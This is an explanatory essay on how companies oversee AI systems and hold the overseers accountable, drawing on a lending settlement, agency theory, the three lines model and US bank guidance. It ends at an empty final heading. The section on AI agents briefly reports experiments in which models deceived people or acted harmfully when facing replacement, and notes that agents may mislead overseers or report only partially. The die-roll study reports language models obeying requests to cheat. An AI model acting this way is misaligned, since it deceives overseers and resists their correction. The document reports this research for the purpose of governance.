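# Internal oversight of AI systems in companies and the accountability of the overseers

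## What internal oversight is and why the overseers need checking

Internal oversight of an AI system means that people or bodies inside the company that builds or uses the system monitor it and have the power to correct or stop it. Companies have handed AI systems many decisions that employees used to make, such as who gets a loan or which online posts are removed, so someone in the company has to watch those systems. These overseers have limited time and their own careers and loyalties, so the company also needs a way to check them.

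Consumer lending is a good example of the whole arrangement. Fifty years ago, an American borrower typically applied in person at a bank, where a loan officer had discretion over whether to lend and at what price. Many people saw that discretion as a potential source of discrimination. Online lenders have since moved the decision to machine-learning models, which reduce or even eliminate human discretion (*Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, 2025).

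Earnest Operations, a student lender formed in 2013, took this approach and ended up in a dispute with a state government. Its models scored each applicant to recommend whether to lend and at what interest rate. Company policy required a senior credit officer or a credit committee to approve any exception. But according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance* with the company (a settlement that takes the place of a lawsuit), until 2018 underwriters could override the models at their own discretion, on both approvals and interest rates. For example, an underwriter could offer better terms to someone with a job at a top law firm even if the score pointed to a higher rate. The office also alleges that Earnest had no written policy on how to make exceptions and no practice for recording them.

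Earnest, a student loan lender, denies the allegations. It settled for $2.5 million (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025) and agreed to create an internal algorithmic oversight team. The team's chairperson is responsible for its work and for testing the models for unfair outcomes.

A lender that has shifted much of the judgment from its loan staff to a model must now appoint a manager and a committee to evaluate the model. Any company that does the same must decide who should oversee the system, when they should step in, and who holds them to account if they approve a harmful model or block a sound one because it threatens somebody's bonus.

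### Basic terms

The developer of an AI system is the company that builds it, and the deployer is the company that uses it. A lender that builds its own scoring model is both. A hospital that buys a diagnostic tool is only a deployer, and its staff can oversee the tool only as far as the developer has made that possible. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, interpreted the draft of the European Union's AI Act as requiring the developer to provide a system that people can oversee and the deployer to oversee it. This division is less clear when a model keeps changing in use. In such cases, Laux would assign oversight duties to the developer case by case, wherever oversight would otherwise be missing.

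An overseer is a person whose job includes watching an AI system or reviewing its outputs. Earnest's underwriters were overseers, whatever their job title. An oversight body is a standing group with the same task, such as a review committee or a committee of the board. An override is a person's decision to replace or disregard the system's output. Escalation means passing a case or problem to someone with more authority. Earnest's written policy allowed underwriters to override the system only if they escalated, and part of the attorney general's complaint is that they overrode it without escalating.

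### First-degree and second-degree oversight

Laux calls oversight first-degree if the overseer can influence the initial output. A doctor who weighs a diagnostic prediction before choosing a treatment exercises first-degree oversight, as does an underwriter who can approve a loan despite a low score. An auditor who examines last year's rejections exercises second-degree oversight, because the auditor can only correct or reverse decisions that applicants have already received. Reviews and appeals are also second-degree oversight.

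Second-degree oversight can have several layers. At Meta, human moderators provide first-degree oversight when they decide whether some of the posts flagged by software should stay up. The Oversight Board is above them and hears appeals against such decisions. In 2022, the Board restored a cartoon about the Colombian police that Meta's partly automated system had taken down.

The test is harder to apply to fully automated systems, because people can act only before such a system goes into use or after it has made a decision. But a developer who sets the fraud score at which a bank refuses a card payment influences every later refusal. Laux therefore leaves open whether developers count as first-degree overseers, to be decided case by case.

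The same difficulty arises for a lender's oversight committee. It corrects decisions the company has already made when it tests last year's loans for bias, but it helps to determine the initial output when it uses the results to change next year's cut-off. A committee can therefore do both of the jobs that Laux distinguishes. Laux notes that the difference may affect who is liable for damages, which is a reason to ask which job the committee is doing at a given moment.

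According to Laux, overseers fail for two reasons. They may lack competence, which includes both missing skills and the ordinary biases that lead people to trust a machine too much or too little. They may also have the wrong incentives, which Laux defines broadly to include money and self-interest as well as boredom and the lack of time to form their own judgment. Combining the two failures with the two degrees gives four areas of concern, which the table illustrates with examples from lending.

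| | First-degree oversight | Second-degree oversight |
|---|---|---|
| **Lack of competence** | An underwriter cannot tell why the model scored an applicant low, and accepts the score | An auditor lacks the statistics to find a bias spread thinly over thousands of loans |
| **Wrong incentives** | An underwriter who wants to close deals approves a borrower whom the model rated as risky | An outside auditor softens the findings in order to win the next contract |

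The Earnest case closely matches the top left cell. Lenders must tell rejected applicants why they were turned down. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleges that when Earnest's software failed to produce a specific reason, an employee had to work out why the model had declined the application, without any insight into what the decision was based on. More diligence would not have helped the employee much without that information.

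Laux answers these failures with six design principles that start from distrust of the overseer and are meant chiefly for public bodies. But the four cells do not account for an overseer who is competent and well motivated but unable to do anything. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) lists four conditions that an effective overseer must meet. The first, which the cells leave out, is causal power, meaning that the person must be able to make a real difference to the system or its effects. The others are sufficient knowledge of the situation, control over one's own actions, and intentions that fit the role, which overlap heavily with Laux's competence and incentives.

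Poland's public employment service shows how an overseer can hold that power formally but not in practice. Between 2014 and 2019 it used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, each with a different level of support. Advisers had the formal authority to override the result, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides for fear of scrutiny from above, according to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025).

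American bank regulators have a similar list. They ask for "effective challenge" to a bank's models, which the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) defines as critical analysis by people with expertise, independence, and enough standing in the organisation to bring about change. An overseer of AI is independent when the people under oversight do not control the overseer's appointment, pay, information or dismissal. The guidance does not cover generative or agentic AI, and regulators will not criticise a bank just for ignoring it, though they may still act against unsafe practices or violations of law.

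### The agency problem

Why should an overseer's incentives go wrong in the first place? Economists have a general answer. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, define an agency relationship as a contract under which one party, the principal, engages another, the agent, to perform a service that involves some delegated decisions. If both look after their own welfare, the agent will not always do what is best for the principal. The agent also usually knows more about the work than the principal does, which makes the divergence hard to spot. This is the agency problem, and Jensen and Meckling give its cost as a sum:

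*agency costs = monitoring costs + bonding costs + residual loss*

Monitoring costs are what the principal spends on controlling the agent's behavior, through pay schemes and operating rules as well as observation. Bonding costs are what the agent spends to guarantee good conduct. Residual loss is the harm from any remaining divergence between the agent's decisions and the principal's interests. For the lender with a new oversight committee, the staff and the annual tests are monitoring costs, the hours model builders spend certifying their own work are bonding costs, and the bad loans that still get approved are residual loss. A company generally cannot get perfect decisions from an agent at no cost, so it has to decide how much to spend on reducing that loss.

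A large experiment in car lending shows the problem among human underwriters. A top-ten American car lender introduced an automated system in 2013. In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2021) studied about two million applications that the lender had randomly assigned to either the system or a human underwriter. The system's loans were 10.2% more profitable. Risky borrowers who wanted to borrow more than 125% of the car's value needed an exception and had to pay a higher rate. Underwriters were competing with other lenders for each loan, and just below the 125% line they could offer risky borrowers a competitive price. They accepted riskier borrowers there than the system did and charged them lower rates. After three years, the system's loans just below the line had a default rate 8 percentage points lower than the underwriters' loans.

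The natural reading is that the underwriter gained from winning the auction while the lender bore the loss, but incentives do not explain the whole gap. In the published version of *Rise of the Machines*, people and machine performed alike on simple, low-risk loans, but people did worse on riskier, more complex ones, which suggests that limited capacity also played a part. The people whom the machine replaced thus showed both of Laux's failures.

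The lender, however, measures success by profit, and across the experiment the machine's loans carried interest rates about 0.44 percentage points higher. The principal here is the company, not the borrower. In another experiment, run by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, some of 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending received recommendations from an AI system, which was built to reduce bias in one version but not in the other. The EDPS reports that the professionals showed no tendency to follow the fair recommendations over the unfair ones, and that they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. By the standards of agency theory these employees did rather well, because they served their principal, but applicants could still be turned away for bad reasons.

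A company that appoints people to watch its AI model still has an agency problem, because those people are agents too. Jensen and Meckling analysed only the relation between owners and top managers, but they held that the problem exists "at every level of management in firms". Sterz and colleagues also point out the irony that the people whose imperfections gave a company its reason to adopt an AI system often end up overseeing it.

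### Accountability

If overseers need checking, someone has to do more than occasionally ask them for an update. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the public administration scholar Mark Bovens, offers a definition strict enough to test whether the checking meets that standard. It defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

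Being held to account requires the possibility of consequences, even if nobody ever imposes any. Without it, a person is merely passing on information. Transparency is not enough for the same reason, since a company can publish its test results without any particular person having the task of questioning them. Control differs from accountability because it includes every means of directing someone's conduct, such as orders and budgets, many of which never require anyone to explain their actions.

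Bovens was writing about European government, but the definition also applies to companies. In a typical company, the chain of authority runs up from the operator who works with the AI system each day to a line manager, the executive or committee responsible for the system, the chief executive, the board of directors, and finally the shareholders, who elect the board. The rejected loan applicant is not part of this chain. Authority passes down the chain, and explanations are supposed to pass up it. The operator is only an actor and the shareholders are only a forum, but everyone between them is both. The committee, for example, questions the operator and then has to explain itself to the chief executive or the board.

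Bovens also describes the problem of many hands, which can keep a forum from finding out who was responsible even when it does ask. He writes of an organisation's conduct as the product of "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". Suppose a lender's model treated some applicants unfairly. A developer chose the inputs, a committee approved them, an underwriter accepted the scores, and someone who has since left wrote the policy. All of them contributed, and an outsider will struggle to establish how much each did.

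An overseer can therefore have authority over a system and answer to nobody. Suppose the lender's committee can suspend the model whenever it likes, but no one has the right to question its decisions and its members keep their seats whatever happens. The committee would have complete control over the model but no forum to answer to, and circulating its minutes to the whole company would not create one.

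If the allegations are right, Earnest's underwriters came close to this position before 2018. They could change a borrower's price, and because the company had no practice of recording their reasons, their superiors were poorly placed to question any particular change. The company did have a forum of sorts for its underwriting rules, since policy required the compliance officer to receive written certification that each new underwriting criterion met the fair lending policy. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, the officer never received one.

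The settlement partly fixes this. It makes the chairperson of the new oversight team responsible for the team's work, but it does not specify whom the chairperson must report to inside Earnest. The forum it creates is outside the company. Earnest must review its own compliance, correct any problems it finds and report to the attorney general, who can demand further reports and raw data and can go to court. That relationship has all of Bovens's elements, although the attorney general is not Earnest's principal. The annual reports end after three years, but the settlement sets no end date for the oversight team. From then on, Earnest's own managers and directors are mainly responsible for questioning the chairperson.

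## What AI was meant to fix in companies, and how the same limits return

Some scholars hoped that machines could take over much of this questioning. *Corporate Technologies and the Tech Nirvana Fallacy*, a 2020 paper by the law professors Enriques and Zetzsche, describes these hopes and argues against them. It covers technologies that help to govern a company rather than to make or sell its products. These include AI tools that suggest executive pay, rate candidates for top jobs or look for breaches of the law, as well as blockchains, which are shared digital records that are hard to alter.

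### The optimists' case

The case for using AI in companies starts from scandals such as the one at Wells Fargo. The bank, one of the largest in America, admitted to opening some 3.5 million accounts without its customers' knowledge, although laws, codes of practice and market pressures should have restrained it. Because these did not keep managers honest, the argument goes, perhaps technology could.

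The finance scholar David Yermack suggested in 2017 that a company could record its ordinary transactions on a public blockchain. Anyone could then put together its accounts at any time, and investors would not have to rely on quarterly statements from managers and auditors. Other optimists concluded that shareholders could watch managers directly, without a board.

Hamdani, Hashai and colleagues argued in *Technological Progress and the Future of the Corporation* (2018) that algorithms might come to make better governance decisions than people on average, because they process more information and have neither biases nor "side interests". Directors often owe their seats to personal connections, and critics accuse them of paying executives handsomely while failing to monitor them. If a board used algorithms to nominate directors, hire and dismiss the chief executive, and set pay, its monitoring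 role would shrink to choosing the algorithms, and the directors could spend their time on strategy. Hamdani and colleagues admitted that this might sound like science fiction.

Optimists also hoped AI would cure groupthink, the tendency of a close-knit group to settle on one view and suppress its doubts. Directors face strong social pressure not to dissent, but a machine can present an unwelcome forecast without that pressure. In 2014, Deep Knowledge Ventures, a venture capital firm in Hong Kong, gave a sort of board seat to VITAL, a program for spotting overhyped start-ups. Enriques and Zetzsche suspect that calling it a board member was a publicity stunt.

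### An algorithm that rates directors

The best evidence for the optimists concerns the choice of directors. Erel, Stern and colleagues (2021), in *Selecting Directors Using Machine Learning*, asked whether an algorithm could predict which new directors would do badly. They identified 41,015 appointments of independent directors at listed American companies between 2000 and 2014, and had voting results for 24,054. They trained several models on appointments up to 2011 and tested them on the 5,578 made from 2012 to 2014. The models used only information that a nominating committee would have had at the time.

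It is hard to measure how well a single director performs, because boards act collectively. Erel and colleagues used the votes that directors receive when they stand for re-election, averaged over their first three years:

*excess votes = support for the director − average support for all directors standing on that board*

Shareholders nearly always re-elect directors, with average support of about 95%, so differences in support between directors are small, but the models predicted them. Directors whose predicted scores from the best-performing kind of model were in the lowest 1% received on average 3.1 percentage points less support than their colleagues, and those in the highest 1% received 1.2 points more. An ordinary linear regression did not distinguish the two groups.

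The researchers also tested whether companies that appointed weak directors had better candidates available. For each appointment, they built a pool of realistic alternatives, about 147 people on average, who had joined the board of a smaller company within 100 miles in the same year. They then compared the votes each appointed director received with the votes these people received on the boards they did join. Directors whose predicted results were in the bottom tenth ranked at the 23rd percentile on average, and those in the top tenth at the 80th. Companies were regularly choosing people whose poor results were predictable, when better candidates were probably available nearby.

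Compared with the candidates the algorithm rated highly, the predictably poor choices were more likely to be men, had larger professional networks and had sat on more boards. Committees may be making an honest mistake by overrating a familiar type of candidate. But companies with weaker governance, such as those where more of the board had joined under the current chief executive, made more of these choices. The researchers found no such link for directors whose poor performance the algorithm had not predicted. That pattern fits an agency problem better than bad luck, though a correlation cannot show what any particular committee was thinking.

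The measure may capture popularity rather than performance. Many investors take voting advice from firms such as Institutional Shareholder Services, which introduced guidelines in 2010 supporting proposals for more women on boards. An algorithm trained on votes could therefore learn the advisers' preferences. Erel and colleagues respond that their results also hold where large institutional investors, who tend to vote more independently, own much of the company. Share prices also suggest that the predictions reflect performance. Around the announcement of an appointment, the company's shares returned 1.94% less than expected for directors in the bottom tenth of predictions and 0.75% more for those in the top tenth.

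Hamdani and colleagues cited an early version of the study as showing that the algorithm's candidates outperform serving directors. The published evidence supports a weaker claim, because the alternative candidates never served on those boards and nobody knows how they would have done. The algorithm may also miss qualities that a company needs, such as government connections or specialist knowledge of an industry. Erel and colleagues recommend using it to aid human judgment, not to replace it.

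They also had no seats on these boards to protect, unlike a real nominating committee, and they chose to predict shareholder support. A chief executive who commissioned the same software could ask it for directors who rarely vote against management.

### The tech nirvana fallacy

Enriques and Zetzsche argue that the optimists compare fallible people with a perfect machine that nobody has built. They call this the tech nirvana fallacy, after an older complaint that legal scholars compare real markets with perfect regulation. Real machines learn from past data, which may be biased or unlike the case at hand, and which can't answer many of the questions that decide a company's future. A board still needs judgment to decide whether to enter a new market or keep its chief executive.

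Some of this is out of date, because they were writing before AI systems could plan and carry out long tasks from plain instructions. They accepted that technology might overcome some of the limits they described, and that the fair benchmark is human performance rather than perfection.

Their central argument, however, concerns the people who select and control the machine, and it holds no matter how good the machine is. In most companies the head of technology reports to the chief executive or the finance chief. Suppliers know who makes the buying decision and design products to please that buyer. If managers control the decision and their interests differ from the shareholders', the software will serve the managers.

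Executive pay is their main example. Suppose pay consultants recommend packages that are too generous, and the company replaces them with an algorithm. The algorithm needs detailed company information, which managers largely control, and somebody has to define what a good package is. The algorithm may process the information flawlessly and still produce the package that best suits whoever controls the process.

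Competition among suppliers might solve this if some built a reputation for software that protects shareholders. Enriques and Zetzsche doubt that it would, because the most useful tools are tailored to one company and need its managers' help to build. Managers also have to want the product, yet a company needs it only if their interests don't perfectly match the shareholders'.

Overconfidence in AI can then make matters worse. Experienced directors know that a chief executive selects what they see and have learned to doubt it. They may be slower to doubt a report from a supposedly objective machine, even when the same chief executive chose the data. Enriques and Zetzsche fear that such directors could become puppets without suspecting it.

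They think the technology could raise or lower agency costs, depending on who controls it, and do not conclude that companies should avoid it. They want board committees to oversee it, but admit that independent directors on such a committee would also lack information and have imperfect incentives.

### How five limits return

The argument is mostly about conflicts of interest, but the optimists also promised relief from other human limits, and each of these limits returns in a different way.

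Automation can remove a conflict of interest. A scoring model has no personal stake in approving a loan, unlike a loan officer who gains from closing the deal. But the person who sets the model's goal may still have a stake, and an experiment suggests that giving orders to a machine makes it easier to act on that stake.

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, paid 597 people according to the die rolls they reported, from one cent for a one to six cents for a six. When people reported the rolls themselves, 95% were honest. Others had to delegate the reporting to a machine, and honesty depended on how they instructed it:

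| How the participant reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported them in person | 95% |
| Wrote an explicit rule for each roll | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second experiment, in which people could choose whether to delegate, gave much the same results. The researchers argue that a vague goal lets people profit from a lie without spelling it out. The stakes were only a few cents, but a sales target or profit goal for an AI system is vague in the same way.

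The experiments also suggest that companies that replace staff with software may lose employees who would refuse to cheat. Participants who wrote their instructions in ordinary language asked machines to cheat no more often than they asked people. But human agents often refused requests to cheat outright, even though they earned more by obeying. Three of the four language models obeyed such requests 98% of the time, and the fourth did so 79% of the time. Newer models have since replaced all four. The most effective remedy was an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, added to the end of each instruction, but somebody has to write such a ban for every task.

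Bias is harder to trace to a person. Software can apply the same standard to everyone, which would help a board that keeps appointing well-connected men. But someone has to choose the examples it learns from. Developers have trained many compliance tools on emails from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal. Enron was unusual even for its time, so a tool trained on its emails may miss fraud elsewhere. Bias can also arise when nobody involved is prejudiced. Enriques and Zetzsche cite a Facebook algorithm that was meant to be gender-neutral but showed adverts for science and technology to more men than women, because advertising to women cost more. Interviewing the staff would not have uncovered that cause.

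AI can relieve scarce attention because software can check every transaction and does not forget old risks. The shortage then moves to the people who check the software. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) treats as a crucial open question how many AI agents one expert can reliably oversee without excessive fatigue. An overworked overseer can save time by letting a system do more without approval. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses Jensen and Meckling's terms to explain that this lowers monitoring costs but raises residual loss, because more actions can go wrong. Like a tired director who skips a report, a tired overseer who widens a system's permissions knows less about what is happening, but also changes what the system can do.

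Unequal information persists because, as Enriques and Zetzsche argue, managers usually control the data and the reporting software. Directors may even depend on managers to understand the technology. The consulting firm BCG recommended in 2026 that chief executives educate their boards about AI. As The Next Web's *Most CEOs think their boards are rushing AI* points out, a board that learns about AI mainly from the chief executive is badly placed to judge the chief executive's AI strategy.

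Managers can also be at a disadvantage themselves. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) uses the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's distinction between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information. If an AI system lists the options and frames the trade-offs, it can gain real authority while managers keep formal authority. For example, a manager who picks one of three plans may never learn that the system discarded a fourth.

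The evidence on groupthink is the thinnest, and VITAL is little more than an anecdote. A program can produce a dissenting forecast, but the directors have to ask for one and take it seriously. A human director who loses a vote can raise the matter again or resign, but the board can ignore a program's forecast unless the company's rules require someone to respond to it. Enriques and Zetzsche also expect a few suppliers to dominate the market. If they are right, many boards could get the same objections from the same software and miss the same problems.

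### How much of the harm returns

A limit can return but do less damage than before. When the car lender automated its underwriting, its profits rose, which meant lower agency costs for its shareholders, even though the system did nothing to put borrowers' interests first.

Automation also concentrates conflicts of interest in fewer people. Suppose a lender replaces 200 underwriters with one model. The lender now has to watch only the few people who set the model's goals and cut-offs, which is easier. But a self-serving choice of cut-off distorts all the loans, not just the share that one underwriter would have handled. Enriques and Zetzsche show that conflicts can survive automation, but they do not estimate whether the easier monitoring outweighs the wider distortion, or how much harm the remaining conflicts will do.

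A system that keeps records may also make a conflict of interest easier to see. Hamdani and colleagues suggested that regulators could require a board to tell shareholders whenever it rejects its own algorithm's candidate. Shareholders could then ask why, which is hard to do when a committee privately chooses a friend of the chief executive. The committee may have good reason to reject the candidate if it knows something the algorithm does not, but Erel and colleagues cite evidence that managers who hire against a test's advice end up with worse hires on average.

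Under this proposal, however, a board could choose an algorithm that recommends the people it already wants, and so have no rejections to report. A useful record would have to cover the choice of algorithm and its goals as well as each decision. In the die-roll experiment, for example, participants who turned the dial towards profit could tell themselves that they had never asked for a lie, but the dial setting revealed their choice. Earnest's underwriters allegedly left no such record.

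### When the agent is an AI system

The optimists assumed that software has no interests, and Enriques and Zetzsche looked for conflicts of interest in the people around it. More recently, researchers have asked whether the AI system can itself be the agent in an agency problem.

In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) applies the idea to AI agents, which plan and carry out complex tasks with little human involvement. A user might tell one to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction does not specify which methods are off limits, when the agent must ask for consent, or whether it may pass work to other agents. The user has given the agent wide discretion, has less information than it does about its actions, and cannot be sure of its loyalty. Human agents pose the same problems, but Kolt argues that the usual remedies may fail for AI agents because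 AI agents work at great speed and scale and people cannot easily interpret their decisions.

Researchers disagree about whether AI agents have goals that conflict with their users'. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) argues that some do, and cites experiments in which models deceived people, or behaved harmfully in simulations after learning that they faced replacement. *Intelligent AI Delegation* says that most current agents arguably have no hidden agenda, though they can still behave in undesirable ways.

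An agency problem can arise without a hidden agenda, however. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) points out that in economic theory, conflicting goals are neither necessary nor sufficient for one. If both sides have the same information, the principal can in theory write a contract that makes even a selfish agent act as the principal wants. When their information differs, an agent with the same incentives as the principal can still do something the principal does not want.

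Personal shopping agents are an example. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) examines agents whose recommendations vary with how wealthy the user appears to be. It makes no assumption that the agent intends anything and compares only the prices of what it recommends:

*average recommended price for wealthier users > average recommended price for poorer users*

The gap can appear even when the user tells the agent to ignore wealth. The user shared personal information to get better advice and may pay more as a result.

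Whether an agent has hidden goals still matters when choosing a remedy. An overseer can learn a lot by asking an honest but mistaken agent to explain its work, but a deceptive agent may use its explanation to mislead the overseer.

Pay is the usual remedy for human agents, and Rauba and colleagues illustrate it with a gold mine. A miner's find is worth either $2,000 or $500. Hard work raises the chance of the larger find from one in three to two in three, but the owner cannot see whether the miner works hard. A miner whose pay does not depend on results has no reason to make the effort, so the owner can expect $1,000. A $100 bonus for the larger find makes the effort worthwhile and raises the owner's expected profit to about $1,433.

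*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that incentive pay does not work on an AI agent, which leaves monitoring (human review) and bonding (built-in limits on what the agent can do). Rauba and colleagues are more hopeful about borrowing from economics, but they too mostly suggest tools other than pay. They propose better monitoring, feedback based on results, and stricter tests before a company delegates anything to the agent.

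According to *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a company monitors an AI agent through records of its actions, explanations and permissions, and has no direct access to its internal condition. The agent can also change after the company delegates a task to it, so a log showing that it stayed within its permissions last month does not establish that it will do so next month. The log may also omit why the agent acted, for example if it relied on a supplier's web page that no employee saw and that the company would have rejected as a source.

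Some companies may try to save their overseers' time by having one AI agent supervise others. Rauba and colleagues argue that this also creates an agency problem between the machines. Each subordinate agent has information that the supervising agent lacks, and may report only part of it. Whoever builds such a system decides what the subordinate agents must report and what the supervising agent passes on to a human, and so needs oversight for the same reason as the manager who selects a company's software.

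## Who inside the company should oversee an AI system

No matter how much of the supervision a company automates, people still have to decide what the monitoring software reports and act on what it finds. Seven kinds of people or bodies below the board could do this. The table shows how they would typically compare at a lender that uses a scoring model, from the underwriter who reads each score to an executive who answers for the whole system.

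| Candidate | What they know | What they can stop | Whom they report to | What biases them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underwriter who uses the scores | The individual applicant | One loan | A lending manager | Sales targets, time pressure and the habit of trusting the score |
| Head of lending, who owns the system | Customers, costs and profits | Any use of the model in lending | The chief executive | A bonus that grows with lending |
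| Developers | The data, the code and the known weaknesses | A new version, or the whole system in an emergency | The head of technology | Pride in their own work, and launch dates |
| Risk and compliance staff | The law, and losses on other products | Whatever company policy lets them veto | The chief risk officer or chief legal officer | Closeness to the business, or fear of blame |
| Internal auditors | How past decisions compare with policy | Nothing directly | The board's audit committee | Reluctance to fall out with managers they work beside |
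| Oversight committee | What its members know and what presenters show them | New uses of the model | The chief executive | Deference to senior members, and shared blame |
| Named executive | Summaries from staff | The whole system | The chief executive | Their own bonus and reputation |

The underwriter looks closely at each applicant but cannot tell from one file whether the model treats a whole group badly. The head of lending sees the totals but gains when they grow. Both use the model, and American regulators have long warned banks not to rely on users to find a model's faults. *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, says that users tend to question the parts of a model that affect their own results or pay, and are less likely to complain about an error that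 helps them. An underwriter on commission will protest when the model rejects a good customer, but earns the same commission on a bad customer whom it wrongly accepts. Users may also decide that a model is safe because its results look good, although almost any lending model's results look good in a strong economy.

The developers know the most about the model, including where the training data are thin and which shortcuts they took to meet the launch date. They can also usually switch the system off faster than anyone else. But their tests cover only the faults they thought of, and they have no special claim to decide how many creditworthy people a lender may wrongly refuse, because that is a judgment about the business and its customers.

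Risk and compliance staff know the law and have seen other products go wrong, but their power varies. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, Schuett (2022) counts a legal and compliance team as part of the business if it makes decisions, and as support if it only gives advice. They also depend on what the business sends them. At Earnest, the compliance officer allegedly never received the certifications that company policy required. Some compliance staff become biased towards the views of the colleagues they work with, while others block too much because a compliance officer is blamed for a scandal but gets little credit for a profitable loan.

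A committee can pool all this knowledge, but it may meet only once a month and read papers written by the head of lending's staff. A named executive can act at once, but mostly relies on what other people report. In general, the people who know the system best also gain from it, and anyone more distant depends on them for information. No single appointment solves this problem, so large companies usually divide the job.

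### The three lines model

Most listed companies divide risk work using the three lines model. The people who run an activity, such as lending, manage its risks. Risk and compliance specialists advise and challenge them. Internal auditors check the work of both groups. The specialists are part of management, but the auditors report to the board.

At the lender, the underwriters, the developers and the head of lending would form the first line, the chief risk officer's staff the second, and internal audit the third. The oversight committee's place depends on its powers. If it approves models, it is making management decisions, and internal audit should examine them as it would any other management decision.

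Failures of risk management helped cause the financial crisis of 2007–08, and the model spread afterwards. In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals in 166 countries, 75% of those familiar with the model said their organisation followed it. In 2022, however, Schuett found no public sign that the big technology companies or the medium-sized AI research labs had adopted it, and worked out how they could.

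In Schuett's version, responsibility for an AI system's risks starts with the manager who leads the product or research project and rises to the executive in charge of products or research. Schuett advises against splitting the top role between executives, because that can dilute responsibility. The chief risk officer answers for the second line's risk management process. Schuett would generally leave a company's AI ethics and technical safety teams out of that line, because in practice they rarely see risk management as their job.

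Schuett's advice for the third line depends on the company. Most big technology companies already had internal auditors, but these auditors often neglected the risks of AI to society, so the companies needed to assign some of them to AI. The research labs usually had no internal audit team and needed to create one or give the task to at least one person. The labs have since set up safety committees of various kinds.

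### Internal audit's line to the board

Non-executive directors work part-time and get most of their information from the executives they oversee. Internal auditors give them a source of information inside the company that those executives do not control. Suppose an auditor pulls 500 loan files and finds 60 overrides with no recorded reason. If the report goes first to the head of lending, the board may hear only that record-keeping is improving. An auditor who reports to the board's audit committee can tell the committee about the 60 unexplained overrides.

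Outside auditors can do similar work, but they may lack context, and the company may not want to show them sensitive material. Their audits also usually cover a single point in time. Schuett therefore sees them as an addition to internal audit, not a replacement.

Critics in other industries complain that internal auditors intervene too late. This is partly inherent in the job, because auditors mostly examine decisions already made. An audit in December does not help someone whom the model wrongly refused in January. Critics also complain that auditors team up with managers instead of monitoring them. Reporting to the board does not remove that temptation, since auditors still need managers to provide and explain files, and may hope for a management job themselves.

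Schuett replies that siding with management and arriving late are not inherent in internal audit, and depend mainly on how a company sets it up and on the people involved. That is plausible, but the benefits depend on the same things, so the existence of an audit department is no evidence that anyone in it would report bad news to the board.

Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the three lines model reduces risk. There is some evidence for internal audit on its own, including studies that link it to stronger controls and to preventing and identifying fraud. In a survey of 37 chief auditors at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of other units, but nobody measured whether the units had become safer.

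Dividing the work can also cause problems. Each group may be less careful because the others are there. Schuett quotes Davies and Zhivitskaya on this point: "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". The specialists may also not realise that they see only what the business chooses to show them.

### Effective challenge

American bank regulators care more about whether criticism has any effect than about which line the critic belongs to. In their 2011 guidance (Federal Reserve reference SR 11-7), they call this "effective challenge" and say it depends on incentives, competence and influence. Critics have stronger incentives if they work separately from the developers and if the bank's pay and culture support them. Competence means the technical skill to analyse the model. Influence comes from explicit authority, standing within the bank and the backing of senior managers.

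Suppose a statistician in a lender's risk department finds that the lender's AI model overstates the incomes of self-employed applicants. The statistician has the skill to prove it and no stake in the launch. But the challenge is not effective if the head of lending can acknowledge the finding and launch the model unchanged.

On 17 April 2026, regulators replaced the 2011 guidance with the guidance that now defines effective challenge by expertise, independence and standing. The OCC's notice of the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdrew the agency's 1997 guidance on credit scoring models. The Federal Reserve expects the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

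The new text keeps the core idea but is looser about structure. The old definition favoured separating critics from developers, while the new one calls for enough independence to stay objective. The guidance adds that the quality of a review depends on its rigour rather than on how the bank organises its risk staff. This is sensible for a bank that cannot afford two teams of modellers, but it also makes it easier for any bank to let the developers' close colleagues do the review.

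The April guidance leaves out generative and agentic AI, so it would cover a conventional scoring model but not an AI agent that interviews applicants and asks them for documents. The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) gave examiners a framework for such systems on 4 November. Following a recent executive order, the OCC uses "super intelligence" for what it used to call AI. The OCC (2026) suggests classifying a system by the harm it could do and the authority it has, not by how advanced it is. A simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may therefore be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents.

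The OCC's framework suggests that a bank may identify accountable executives and an owner for each use of AI, and give someone authority to approve a system at important stages of its life, according to a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). A bank breaks no rule by ignoring these suggestions. However, Tolomia (2026), in *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus*, reports that routine examinations now include detailed questions about AI governance, suppliers and kill switches. A bank will find those questions hard to answer if it has no clear owner for each system.

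### Central, dispersed and mixed authority

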